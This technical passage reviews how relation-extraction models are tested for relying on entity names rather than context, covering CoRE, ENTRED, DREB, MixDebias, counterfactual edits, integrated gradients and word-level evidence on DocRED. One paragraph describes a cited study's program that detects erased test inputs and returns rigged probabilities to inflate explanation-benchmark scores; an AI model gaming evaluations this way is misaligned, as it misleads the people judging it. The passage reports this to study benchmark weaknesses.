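In one of Wang and colleagues' examples from TACRED, a farmhand called Bibi quarrels with fellow workers who demand that she convert to Islam. The correct label for "Bibi" and "Islam" is "no relation", but IRE output "religion" whether it was given the full sentence or only the names. The method corrected this to "no relation". It also removed a false "country of headquarters" label for ShopperTrak and the U.S. from a sentence in which the company estimates the number of shoppers there.

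These are selected cases, and the Bibi example is weaker evidence that the model uses the context than it seems. The entity types allow only "religion" and "no relation", so a large enough penalty on "religion" would produce the right answer even if the model made no use of the text about the quarrel.

### A test set that leaves out helpful names

The main results are macro F1 scores, which average F1 across relations so that rare relations count as much as common ones. On the full TACRED test set, CoRE raised the score of LUKE, the model pretrained on entities, from 58.8 to 61.7. Without the names-only term, the corrected score was 59.5, so most of the improvement came from subtracting the influence of the names.

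Wang and colleagues also built a harder test set by keeping only the items for which the names-only prediction differs from the correct label. The table includes versions of the models that they trained with special symbols in place of the names:

| Model | Full TACRED | Filtered TACRED | Filtered Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 58.8 | 51.9 | 65.3 |
| LUKE, names masked | 57.9 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
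| LUKE with CoRE | 61.7 | 69.3 | 83.1 |
| IRE | 63.1 | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| IRE, names masked | 61.4 | 57.3 | 68.9 |
| IRE with CoRE | 64.4 | 73.6 | 85.4 |

CoRE improves LUKE by 17.4 points on the filtered TACRED set, compared with 2.9 on the full set. Much of the difference probably comes from the filter, which uses the same kind of prediction that CoRE subtracts.

Let a be the relation with the highest names-only score, and r the correct relation. With a positive λ₁, the names-only term changes the lead of r over a by

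λ₁ × (names-only score of a − names-only score of r)

This is never negative, because no relation has a higher names-only score than a. In the filtered set, a is always wrong, so the subtraction always helps the correct relation against a. In the discarded items, a is correct, and the subtraction reduces its lead over all the other relations. The filter therefore removes exactly the items where the subtraction can only do harm.

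The advantage is clearest when only two labels are possible, as with Bibi and Islam. If the names-only prediction is "religion", the filter keeps the item only when the correct label is "no relation", and if the prediction is "no relation", it keeps the item only when the correct label is "religion". A program that always outputs the opposite of the names-only prediction would therefore be right on every kept item without using the sentences.

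The results in the table fit this explanation. With CoRE, LUKE scores higher on the filtered set than on the full set, which is odd if the filtered items are harder. Names can't mislead the version of LUKE that has them masked, yet it scores only 54.5 on the filtered set. Masking removes some useful information, but it lowers LUKE's score on the full set by only 0.9 points. So better reading probably doesn't explain all of CoRE's 14.8-point lead over the masked version.

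In CoRE's favour, Wang and colleagues didn't tune its weights on the filtered set. A fairer comparison would rule out the top names-only relation for every model, or filter the items with an unrelated model. Until someone runs one, CoRE's gains on the full set, 2.9 points for LUKE and 1.3 for IRE, are the better estimate of how much it helps.

If the filter uses each model's own names-only predictions, an uncorrected model that always gave the same answers with the context as without it would have a filtered score of zero. LUKE's 51.9 would then mean that the context often changes its answer. This is compatible with a high Hit@1, since a model can rely on the names where they agree with the text and still use the context to reach a different answer elsewhere.

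### Erased text is unlike training text

All of these tests give the model fragments such as "SpaceX Elon Musk", which it may never have seen in training. Its output may therefore reflect the unusual form of the input rather than the missing information.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol and comparing the two outputs. But the mask symbol never appeared in this training, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. The resulting score is weak evidence of what the model learned from the data.

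For a given trained model, erasing the words did cause the change in the output, and Hase and colleagues don't deny this. They object that people expect an importance score to show how the model learned to use a word, and a score that depends on random starting weights shows something else.

Deleting an unimportant token can make it look important, because the deletion damages the sentence. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a model rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this to 0.890, although the comma has nothing to do with whether the review is positive.

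The same effect could hide a name shortcut. If the bare names get a low probability only because they don't form a sentence, the context will seem to matter more than it does. Adding "was founded by" also makes the input look more like normal text, which could raise the probability whatever the words mean. A useful control is to add the same number of other context words to the names and see whether they help as much. *ERASER* includes a similar control that ranks words at random. On its collection of short sentence pairs, random ranking gave a sufficiency of 0.487, better than the 0.583 for ranking by attention (lower is better).

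The empty input in CoRE is the most damaged of all. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked every word given to ordinarily trained RoBERTa models, and the models did worse than always predicting the most common label. So Y_empty may not cleanly measure a model's preference for common labels. This weakens the causal interpretation of CoRE but doesn't invalidate its accuracy on the full test set, because its weights were chosen to work best on validation data. The same problem affects a proposal described in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) to adjust sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the model's output for an all-zero input.

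A model can exploit the difference between normal and erased text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a normal text, a rationale alone or a text without its rationale. Their program returned the original model's output for normal texts. It set the probability of the predicted label to 1 for a rationale alone and to 0 for a text without its rationale.

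On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or rationales for normal texts. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the trick, compared with 0.38 for the best ordinary method without it. A similar program could detect a bare pair of names and output a low probability for it, so the tests above would miss a name shortcut. Ordinary training does not reward this behaviour, but the example shows that a model's behaviour on erased text can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on normal text.

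#### Training on erased text

One response is to train models on erased text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text that kept the label but only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on erased text by up to 22.9 points. Madsen and colleagues masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch, and found no loss of accuracy on normal text across 16 datasets.

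Retraining lowered comprehensiveness by 3 to 24 points in the five datasets Hase and colleagues show, when they searched for the best rationale by trying random ones. Damage to the text may have inflated the original scores. But the retrained models had also learned to make predictions from fewer words, so removing words may have affected their predictions less.

In relation extraction, this remedy could create the problem the test is meant to detect. An erased copy of the founding sentence may contain "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" but not "founded", and still have the label "founded by". Training on many such copies teaches a model to predict relations from names. The risk is lower for film reviews, because a random part of a favourable review often still sounds favourable. For relations, a safer version might give a copy its original label only if it still contains the relation words.

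The predictor in a select-then-predict model trains only on rationales, so the full text may differ from its training inputs. Bare entity names resemble those inputs only if the selector often kept only the names during training.

#### Filling the gaps

Another reply is to put something harmless in place of the missing words. Brinner and Zarrieß use padding symbols in their mask optimisation, because a model learns during training that these carry no information. Kim and colleagues' comma shows that this doesn't always work. Their own solution is to fill each gap with words that BERT considers likely there, and to average the model's outputs:

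p(label | text without word i) = Σ p(label | text with w in place of word i) × p(w | rest of the text)

The sum runs over the possible replacement words w. Replacing the comma with "a" gives a probability of 0.977 for a positive review, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. BERT assigns both words a low probability in that position, so neither has much weight in the sum.

Replacing words with BERT's suggestions works better for removing single words than for removing the whole context. In their tests, Kim and colleagues replaced no more than 20% of the words, because BERT's suggestions may get worse as more of the text goes missing. A names-only test has to replace five of the eight words in the SpaceX sentence. BERT's input also includes the two names, so it may fill the gap with "was founded by" again and restore the evidence the test was supposed to remove.

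Hase and colleagues compared five ways of erasing random words, assuming that a model's accuracy drops less when the resulting text is more familiar to it. Replacing words with mask symbols and hiding them from the model's attention worked best. Filling the gaps with likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy isn't a perfect measure of familiarity, because a likely word can also change the meaning of a text. Once a model had trained on text with words erased, the choice of method hardly mattered. Kamp and colleagues also found that deleting and masking words gave similar sufficiency scores.

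#### Training a separate model on names

A third reply is to train a new model that receives only names, as Peng and colleagues did, so that bare names are normal input. But the new model is not the one that needed explaining, an objection Hsia and colleagues raise to retraining in general.

The two kinds of names-only test therefore work best together. If the separate model can't predict the labels but the original keeps its answers without the context, the original may be relying on facts from pretraining or reacting strangely to bare names. If the separate model predicts the labels well and the original also keeps its answers, the original is probably using a name shortcut. If the separate model predicts the labels well but the original changes its answers, the data contain a name shortcut, but the original may have read the context or may have failed because bare names are unfamiliar.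 Replacing the names inside a complete sentence can help distinguish these last two explanations, because the model then receives text like its training data.

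## Tests that swap the names or change the stated relation

A name swap tests whether a model took the relation from the context. If it did, "Harlow Freight was founded in 2002 by Nadia Brandt" (both names invented) should get the same label as the SpaceX sentence, and the rationale should quote the same relation words. The opposite edit keeps the names and changes the stated relation, so "SpaceX was sued in 2002 by Elon Musk" should get a new label and a new rationale.

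Both tests check whether an explanation correctly predicts what the model will do on altered text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to language models in *Would this change your answer?*, and one of their cases is a name swap. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named a and b instead, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, although the code did the same thing. The explanation "the parameter names misled the model" predicts this result. Similarly, if an explanation for a "founded by" answer cites only the entity names, it implies that changing the names should change the answer and changing the verb should not.

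### What the two edits show together

Suppose a model outputs "founded by" for the original SpaceX sentence. If "sued" isn't on the list of relations, there are four main outcomes:

| Output after swapping the names | Output after changing "founded" to "sued" | What the model probably relied on | A names-only rationale is | A rationale with "was founded by" is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| founded by | no relation | The relation words | Unfaithful | Supported |
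| no relation | founded by | These particular names | Supported | Unfaithful |
| founded by | founded by | The entity types, or whichever of the names and the phrase was available | Incomplete at best | Incomplete at best |
| no relation | no relation | The names and the phrase together | Incomplete | Supported if it also cites the names |

A model can pass either test alone for the wrong reason. If it outputs "founded by" for every organization-person pair, it passes the name swap, and only the relation edit exposes the problem. The name swap is needed to catch a model that predicts the relation only when it both recognises the pair and sees the phrase stating the relation, because that model passes the relation edit.

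Making both edits at once resolves the ambiguity in the third row. Given "Harlow Freight was sued in 2002 by Nadia Brandt", a model that relies on entity types still outputs "founded by". A model that could use either the original names or the original phrase now has neither, and should output "no relation".

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single changed answer proves little. Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses per prompt. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by at most 15. They also tested whether three tools for interpreting a model's internal activations helped another language model predict an edit's effect. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, so running the edit is still safer than predicting its effect.

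### ENTRED

The best-known name-swap test for single sentences is ENTRED, which Wang, Hooi and colleagues built from the TACRED test set in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023). More than 10% of the test instances had a wrongly marked entity, such as "his" marked as an organization, so they removed these, leaving 12,419 of 15,509 instances. They replaced only the names of people and organizations, because swapping names within a mixed class such as "miscellaneous" could easily break a sentence.

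The new names came at random from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organizations, mostly taken from Wikipedia. The procedure was a loop:

1. Run a model and collect the instances that it labels correctly.
2. Give these instances new names of the same type.
3. Repeat, by default up to 200 times.

The loop searches for names that cause errors, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical swap. If each new pair of names had only a 1% chance of causing an error, 200 rounds would produce at least one error in 87% of instances.

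Wang and colleagues counted shortcuts by masking the context and checking whether LUKE predicted the correct label from the names alone. It did in more than 70% of instances in TACRED and its two revised versions. However, "no relation" is so common in TACRED that a model would also exceed 70% by predicting it for every pair of names. The counts for individual relations are more informative. For many relations, replacing the names cut the share of shortcuts by more than half.

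The gain in variety is easier to interpret. In the original test set, only 420 different names serve as the subject of all 15,509 instances, and "ShopperTrak" alone appears in 270. ENTRED has more than 25 times as many different subjects. The F1 scores were:

| Model | TACRED | ENTRED |
|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| LUKE with CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 |
| LUKE, types in place of names | 44.9 | 45.9 |
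| IRE | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| IRE with CoRE | 74.7 | 64.2 |
| IRE, types in place of names | 60.9 | 61.3 |

LUKE lost 38% of its score (the paper reports 44%, which doesn't match its own figures) and IRE lost 34%. The rows with types serve as a control because those models aren't given the names. They scored about the same on both sets, so ENTRED's sentences aren't harder in some other way. On ENTRED, IRE scored 12 points higher without the names than with them.

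The size of the loss is less certain. Mensah and colleagues used the same approach and found a much smaller loss for LUKE on TACRED, and a loss of only 5.1 points on BioRED, a biomedical dataset. A different number of rounds in the loop could explain much of the gap.

### DREB and MixDebias

He et al. criticised both earlier ways of making TACRED harder. The filtered test set used for CoRE contains a much smaller share of "no relation" items than the original, so a model can raise its score just by predicting relations more often. ENTRED keeps the sentences but picks names without regard to how well they fit the context.

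Their own test set, DREB, keeps every label in its original proportion. It replaces the entities with others of the same type from the database Wikidata, and two models screen the candidates. The first, the Bias Evaluator, is a network trained to predict the relation from the names alone, and it selects replacements that give little away. The second is GPT-2, an older language model, which scores how natural each candidate sentence is by its perplexity:

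log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where w₁ to wₙ are the words of the sentence. The more predictable the words, the lower the perplexity, and DREB keeps the candidate with the lowest. He and colleagues compared the swapped and original sentences on a two-dimensional map of their meanings. With the perplexity check the two groups largely overlapped, and without it they visibly drifted apart.

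Low perplexity means that a sentence reads smoothly, but the new names may still not make sense in it. The Bias Evaluator learns from TACRED's training set, so it mainly detects remembered labels and may miss facts that a larger model stored in pretraining. This second limit probably matters little, because two names drawn separately from Wikidata will rarely have a well-known relation.

MixDebias, the training method that He and colleagues proposed alongside DREB, swaps names during training. For each training sentence it creates a copy with other names of the same type, and it penalises the model if its outputs for the two differ:

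loss = −(1 − P_bias) log P + (β/2) × [KL(P ‖ P_swapped) + KL(P_swapped ‖ P)]

In the first term, P is the probability of the correct label. P_bias estimates how much of that probability comes from the names, by subtracting a multiple of the probability the model gives when it sees only the context. The term gives less weight to sentences where P_bias is large. In the bracket, P and P_swapped are the model's full outputs on the original sentence and on the copy with new names. Suppose there are two possible labels, β is 1, and the model gives "founded by" a probability of 0.97 with the original names. The penalty is about 1.1 if that probability falls to 0.40 with the new names, and 0.005 if it falls to 0.95.

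The F1 scores on two of the three collections were:

| Model | TACRED | TACRED, DREB version | Re-TACRED | Re-TACRED, DREB version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 70.8 | 44.4 | 88.9 | 39.4 |
| LUKE with CoRE | 70.0 | 47.9 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| LUKE with MixDebias | 69.9 | 62.4 | 88.0 | 77.7 |
| IRE | 71.3 | 50.9 | 87.4 | 46.3 |
| IRE with CoRE | 70.4 | 55.0 | 86.2 | 48.4 |
| IRE with MixDebias | 72.0 | 70.0 | 87.3 | 82.2 |

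CoRE added 16.7 points to LUKE on ENTRED but only 3.5 here, which makes it more likely that its largest gains depend on how the test set was built. The drop on Re-TACRED is surprisingly large, since that collection has the cleanest labels. But Re-TACRED also has a different list of relations, so the cleaner labels may not be the cause.

MixDebias nearly closes the gap for IRE on TACRED, almost entirely because of the swapped copies. Without them, LUKE's score on the DREB version of TACRED fell from 62.4 to 45.8, while removing the reweighting of the first term lowered it by only 0.4 points. The method therefore trains a model on the same operation that the test applies. A high score shows that the model no longer depends on particular names, but the model could still be relying on entity types.

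### Swaps in whole documents

Random replacement works badly in documents, where one entity may take part in many relations and appear under several names. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (Meng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) looks up each entity's precise type in Wikidata, such as "boy band" or "record label", and gives each of the entity's aliases a separate new name. For example, it replaces "Sony Music" with "Matador Records" and "Sony" with "Matador".

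The three models tested lost between 21% and 31% of their F1. The best one fell from 79.3 to 57.0 on Re-DocRED. Most of the new errors were missed relations. For one model, recall dropped from 65.5% to 37.2%, while precision dropped only from 85.0% to 81.5%. The relative loss was about twice as large for relations that span several sentences as for those within one sentence. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, fell from 32.4 to 23.1.

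These losses don't show whether the models had used stored facts about the entities or labels remembered from training, because the new entities made both less available. They were more obscure, with a median of 13 relations in Wikidata instead of 81, and the share of mentions that appear in the training set fell from 27.3% to 6.9%.

Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, measured pairwise consistency, the share of correctly extracted relations that a model also extracts after the names are swapped. A model trained on Re-DocRED scored 68.6%. Adding swapped documents to the training data raised this to 88.3% but lowered F1 on real documents from 78.0 to 76.3. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the first model's inconsistency, which exceeds 30%, to bias from names and facts stored in the model. However, when they checked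 50 swapped relations by hand, only 45 were still evident from the text, so faulty swaps could account for up to a third of the inconsistency.

### Changing the relation words

Researchers have mostly used relation edits to create training data, and few have used them as tests. Relation edits are harder to automate than name swaps because the editor has to know which words state the relation and what the new label should be.

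*Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification* (2022) describes a method that replaces the words linking two entities with similar linking words from another sentence. For "Wine is in the bottle", the replacement comes from "Letter is from the city". The method keeps the new sentence only if a trained model labels it differently from the original. This filter may be acceptable for making training data, but it would invalidate a test because it discards the cases in which the edit did not change the model's label.

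Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, asked GPT-3.5 to find the relation words, replace them and supply the new label. In a sample of 100 results checked by people, most errors either put the subject and object in the wrong order or applied the new relation to the wrong entity. For the pair "charcoal" and "painters", one edited sentence called beech and vine the origin of the charcoal, so the new relation did not involve painters. Adding such examples to small TACRED training sets lowered F1 by about 4 points. Newer language models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a person still needs to check the edits before they are used as a test.

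### A relation stated about another pair

In ordinary text, a model can also attach a stated relation to the wrong entity. Suppose a model is asked how SpaceX and Shotwell are related in the sentence "Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX, introduced its president, Gwynne Shotwell", and it outputs "founded by" and cites "founded". The rationale is faithful, since the model did rely on that word. The model also responds correctly to both edits, keeping its answer when SpaceX and Shotwell get new names and changing it when "sued" replaces "founded". But the answer is wrong, because the sentence names Musk as the founder.

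Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg built a test for this error in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*. They suspected that models follow a rule they call the event+type heuristic, which outputs a relation if

(the text states the relation about anyone) and (the two entities have suitable types)

In a sentence that begins "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", this rule also gives John the birth date 1561. TACRED does little to discourage the rule, because only 3.46% of its sentences have two entity pairs with different labels.

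To find difficult cases, Rosenman and colleagues ran a SpanBERT relation model over more than 10 million Wikipedia sentences. They looked for those in which it assigned the same relation to two or more pairs, since at least one of these answers was probably wrong. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of them labelled every candidate pair by hand. The result has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 yes-or-no questions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

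| Model | Relation holds for the pair | Relation doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 89.7 | 42.5 |
| KnowBERT | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| BERT | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| SpanBERT trained on question answering | 71.5 | 78.7 |

SpanBERT's 42.5% is partly due to the selection of sentences it had probably gotten wrong. The other three relation models weren't used to select the sentences, and they still accepted about 35% of the wrong pairs. The question-answering model had to answer questions such as "Who founded SpaceX?" with words from the text, which makes it harder to ignore who did what. It did better on the wrong pairs even though its F1 on TACRED was more than 10 points lower.

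The error is also fairly easy to train away. After Rosenman and colleagues added half of the challenge set to the training data, SpanBERT's accuracy on the wrong pairs in the other half rose from 41.6% to 83.4%. Its TACRED score rose only from 70.8 to 71.0, so TACRED's own test set would hardly have revealed either the problem or the improvement.

The relation words in a rationale need to be tied to a specific pair of entities. Showing "founded" next to the names SpaceX and Gwynne Shotwell makes the false answer that Shotwell founded SpaceX look convincing. A rationale that also included "Elon Musk, who" would reveal the mistake. A tester can check for this problem by keeping the sentence the same and asking about a different pair of entities of the same types. The label should change. If it doesn't, even a rationale full of relation words is not evidence that the model read the sentence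 carefully.

### What a swap can break

Some name swaps remove legitimate evidence. One ENTRED example replaces the names of a mother and daughter, both surnamed Kercher, with Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, and LUKE's output changes from "children" to "no relation". This is an error, because the word "mother" still states the relation. But the swap also removed the shared surname, which was a fair clue, and gave one of the women a man's name.

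Mensah and colleagues' scores for individual relations fit this concern. When LUKE was trained with their method, its score for an organization's alternative names fell from 91.6 to 78.9 after the swap, while its score for a person's age rose slightly, from 95.5 to 97.6. An abbreviation resembles the full name, so replacing names at random destroys real evidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the score for a person's employer also fell, from 71.6 to 55.3, and names rarely contain such clues about employment.

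New names can also add false evidence. Another ENTRED swap put the American Association of University Women and Willingboro Chapter into a sentence about a loan agreement. LUKE predicted "members", the relation the two names suggest, although the sentence states no relation between them.

A swap may change the implied type even if the broad type stays the same. Mensah and colleagues show a company filing in which the swap replaced the employer with the Roosevelt Institute, and their model output the relation for university employees instead of the general employment relation. The original label was still correct because the Roosevelt Institute is a think tank. If the swap had inserted a university, the model's answer would have been right, but the test would have counted it as an error.

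Other swapped sentences are odd, such as one in which an organization named DBU Funen manufactures armor rods for electrical conductors in Ohio. A model may be less certain about such a sentence for reasons unrelated to a name shortcut.

Name swaps can also miss later references to the same entity. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of question-answering texts with swapped entities, lists as a limitation that it leaves pronouns and abbreviations for the replaced entity unchanged. If "Nadia Brandt" replaces "Elon Musk" but a later "he" or "Musk" remains, the text seems to involve another person, and a careful reader may no longer find the relation.

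### Scoring the rationale on the same pairs

Most of these tests score only the prediction, but the same pairs of sentences can test the rationale. After a name swap, the cited context words should stay the same. Let R be the cited context words in the original sentence and R′ those in the swapped one, leaving out the names in both. Their overlap is

overlap = 2 × |R ∩ R′| / (|R| + |R′|)

where |R| is the number of words in R. If the rationale shrinks from "was founded by" to "founded by", the overlap is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) uses a score of this kind, called Rationale Shift F1, to compare rationales before and after an attack on the text. A names-only rationale has no context words to compare, so a tester should count such cases separately and not treat them as perfectly stable.

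After a relation edit, the rationale should include the new relation words. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) measures the share of inserted text that ends up in the rationale. A low share is good there because the inserted text is a distraction, but after a relation edit the share of new relation words should be high.

Neither score is enough without the prediction, as two invented models show:

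| Sentence | Model A: output and cited context words | Model B: output and cited context words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | founded by; "founded by" | founded by; "founded by" |
| Names swapped | founded by; "founded by" | no relation; "founded by" |
| "Founded" changed to "sued" | no relation; "sued by" | founded by; "sued by" |

The rationales are identical and look perfect, but Model B's answers depend on the names. Its last row is the clearest sign of an unfaithful rationale, because the rationale is "sued by" while the answer is "founded by". A sensible rule is therefore to pass an item only if the prediction and the rationale are both correct after each edit. As with pairwise consistency, the test should include only items that the model labelled correctly before the edits.

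Rationales can also change for no good reason, as in the synonym test by Zheng and colleagues. People judged that 91 of 100 such edits preserved the sentiment of the review, and that the original rationale remained adequate for all 91. A tester who sees the rationale change after a name swap should therefore also make a harmless edit, such as changing "in 2002" to "in 2003", and check whether the rationale changes just as often.

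## Comparing a model's evidence with words people marked

A rationale can stay the same under every harmless edit and still consist of the wrong words. Checking for this requires a record of which words state each relation. DocRED's annotators marked only whole sentences. Chen and colleagues added word-level marks to part of DocRED and used them to examine six document-level models from 2020 to 2022.

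### Word-level evidence for DocRED

The annotators read documents from DocRED's validation set and marked every word they needed to infer each labelled relation. Where one text mentions World War II, "which starting at Sep1, 1939", they marked "starting at" for the relation "start time" between the war and the date. They also marked 1,521 pronouns that refer to entities, because DocRED's lists of mentions leave pronouns out.

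A document may support a relation in several ways, and an annotator who has found one can easily overlook the others. Chen and colleagues therefore masked the marked words and had another annotator try to infer the relation. If that annotator still could, they marked more words and passed the document on, until nobody had anything to add. The annotations cover 699 documents and 7,342 facts, with 27,732 evidence words, or nearly four per fact.

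The rule works only if annotators ignore what they already know, because someone who recognises "Obama" and "the US" can supply the relation even when every other word is masked. The new annotators found 44 facts that the text didn't support, under 1% of the total. Either unsupported facts were rare in these documents, or the new annotators sometimes relied on memory for the same facts as the original annotators.

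Sentence-level evidence hides a name shortcut because the names and the relation words are often in the same sentence. In one document, a model correctly outputs that the gymnast Věra Čáslavská is a Czech citizen. Its most influential words include "and" and her name, while people marked "their nation". All of these words come from one sentence, so the model and the people would agree at the sentence level even though their words don't overlap. *DocRED-HWE*, the public repository for the annotations, lists 12,000 evidence sentences for the same facts, with an average of only 2.3 marked words per sentence. A model can pick the right sentence without using any of those words.

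### What integrated gradients can and can't detect

To find the models' most influential words, Chen and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It fades the text in from a neutral input and adds up the model's response along the way. A reduced example shows why it does this. Let n stand for the names and w for the relation words, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The score of the names is then

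score(names) = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂n dα, with n = w = α

where F is the model's output for "founded by". Two invented models give these results:

| | Model that needs both: F = n × w | Model that needs either: F = n + w − n × w |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the names alone | 0 | 1 |
| Output for the full text | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient for the names, at the full text | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, names | 0.5 | 0.5 |
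| Integrated gradients, relation words | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain gradient fails for the second model. When both sources are present, a small change to either one does not change the model's output, so both get a score of zero. This is called saturation, and *Normal vs. Adversarial* (2021), an earlier study of relation extraction, uses integrated gradients to avoid it.

But integrated gradients gives the two models identical scores, although only the second would output "founded by" from the names alone. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network applies to them. A high score for the names therefore shows that they affected the output, but a tester has to remove the context to find out whether the names were enough to produce it.

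The method also scores each coordinate of a word's vector separately, and researchers combine these scores in different ways. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) adds them, while *Normal vs. Adversarial* takes the length of the vector of scores. If a word has coordinate scores of 0.5 and −0.4, the sum is 0.1 but the length is 0.64. The choice can therefore affect whether a word ranks near the top of the list.

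### Names and punctuation among the top words

Chen and colleagues collected the five highest-scoring words for each prediction by ATLOP, a model that runs a RoBERTa encoder over the whole document. Punctuation marks, especially full stops, and parts of entity names were common among these words. The results were similar for DocuNet, which builds a graph of the entities. ATLOP's scores also depended on a word's position in the document, although the words people marked were spread almost evenly.

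They then gave the models short texts of the form "A X B", where A and B are the two names and X is the top-scoring words in their original order. The models had never trained on bare names, but with X empty they reached an F1 of 53%, about 85% of their original score.

The 53% may not be comparable with the original score. The words in X depend on a particular relation, so the test may have included only entity pairs that have one. An average document in the annotated set has about 20 entities, which form 380 ordered pairs, but only ten or eleven labelled facts. Leaving out the unrelated pairs would remove most opportunities for false answers.

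Adding the highest-scoring words to the names lowered F1. If the models had relied on these words, restoring them should have helped. Chen and colleagues point to word positions, which change when most of the document is missing. The fragments may also have confused the models, or the attribution scores may have been wrong.

### Editing the marked words

The word-level marks also allow a test that doesn't depend on attribution scores. Chen and colleagues edited the marked words in three ways and counted how many of a model's predicted relations changed:

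- They masked all the marked words, so that the document no longer supported the relation.
- They replaced one marked word with its antonym, or added "not" after a form of "be".
- They replaced one marked word with a synonym, which should leave the relation intact.

The table gives the percentage of predicted relations that changed. A model that relies on the marked words should score high in the first two columns and low in the third.

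| Model | Marked words masked | Antonym | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP with BERT | 20.6 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| ATLOP with RoBERTa | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| DocuNet | 16.8 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| SSAN | 14.5 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| EIDER | 14.6 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| KD | 11.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

When all the words people had marked as evidence were masked, the models still gave the same answer in about four out of five cases or more. The masks themselves probably don't explain this result, because trained models are unfamiliar with mask symbols, which would, if anything, make their answers less stable. But a model that can use either the names or the relation words would also keep its answer. The test therefore shows that the models didn't need the marked words to reach those answers, which doesn't rule out that they used them.

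The antonym test addresses this gap by making the text contradict the relation. When "ending at" replaced "starting at" in the World War II sentence, the model still output "start time". Synonym replacements control for the effect of changing any word. Antonyms changed predictions only 3 to 7 percentage points more often than synonyms did, so the reversed meaning can explain very few of the changes.

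Some of the antonym edits may have been faulty. A program replaced the first suitable word it found with an antonym from the dictionary WordNet, and that antonym may fit a different sense of the word. Chen and colleagues limited the test to facts with a single line of evidence, but they don't report having people check the edited sentences. Even if half of the edits had failed to remove the relation, a careful reader would have changed about 50% of the answers, while every model changed fewer than 10%.

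### Editing the names

Three further edits left the context alone and changed the names. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Original | Names masked | Names unseen in training | Names shuffled within the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLOP with BERT | 61.09 | 6.39 | 6.08 | 14.16 |
| ATLOP with RoBERTa | 63.18 | 27.29 | 7.35 | 17.50 |
| DocuNet | 63.91 | 8.62 | 8.08 | 18.55 |
| SSAN | 62.08 | 35.41 | 6.09 | 22.72 |
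| EIDER | 64.28 | 35.45 | 8.46 | 23.00 |
| KD | 67.12 | 29.74 | 7.57 | 20.35 |

KD had the highest original score and trained on a large amount of automatically labelled data. With unseen names, its F1 fell from 67.12 to 7.57. It also responded least to edits of the marked words. It seems to have learned more about names than about context from the extra data, as one would expect when the labels come from a database.

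A loss of nearly 90% probably overstates how much the models depended on particular names. Chen and colleagues don't mention matching the new names to the old types, and shuffling can put a date where a person was, which also removes legitimate evidence about type. Meng and colleagues matched types closely and found far smaller losses. Their figures aren't strictly comparable because they used different models and cleaner labels, but they are the better estimate of the effect of a sensible name swap.

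### Mean average precision

Chen and colleagues also wanted a single number for how well a model's evidence matches the human marks. They borrowed mean average precision, or MAP, from the evaluation of recommender systems. In their version, the list of recommendations is the document's words ranked by attribution score, and the relevant items are the marked words. For one fact and the top K words,

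AP(K) = (1/K) × Σ P(i) × hit(i), summed over ranks i = 1 to K

where hit(i) is 1 if people marked the word at rank i and 0 otherwise, and P(i) is the share of marked words among the first i. MAP(K) is the average of AP(K) over all facts.

Suppose that people marked "was founded by" in the SpaceX sentence, and a model's top four words are these:

| Rank | Word | Marked? | P(i) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
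| 1 | SpaceX | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | founded | yes | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Musk | no | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | by | yes | 2/4 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1, so AP(4) = 1/4 = 0.25. If "founded" and "by" came first, the same four words would score 0.50. If "SpaceX", "Elon" and "Musk" came before "founded", the score would be about 0.06.

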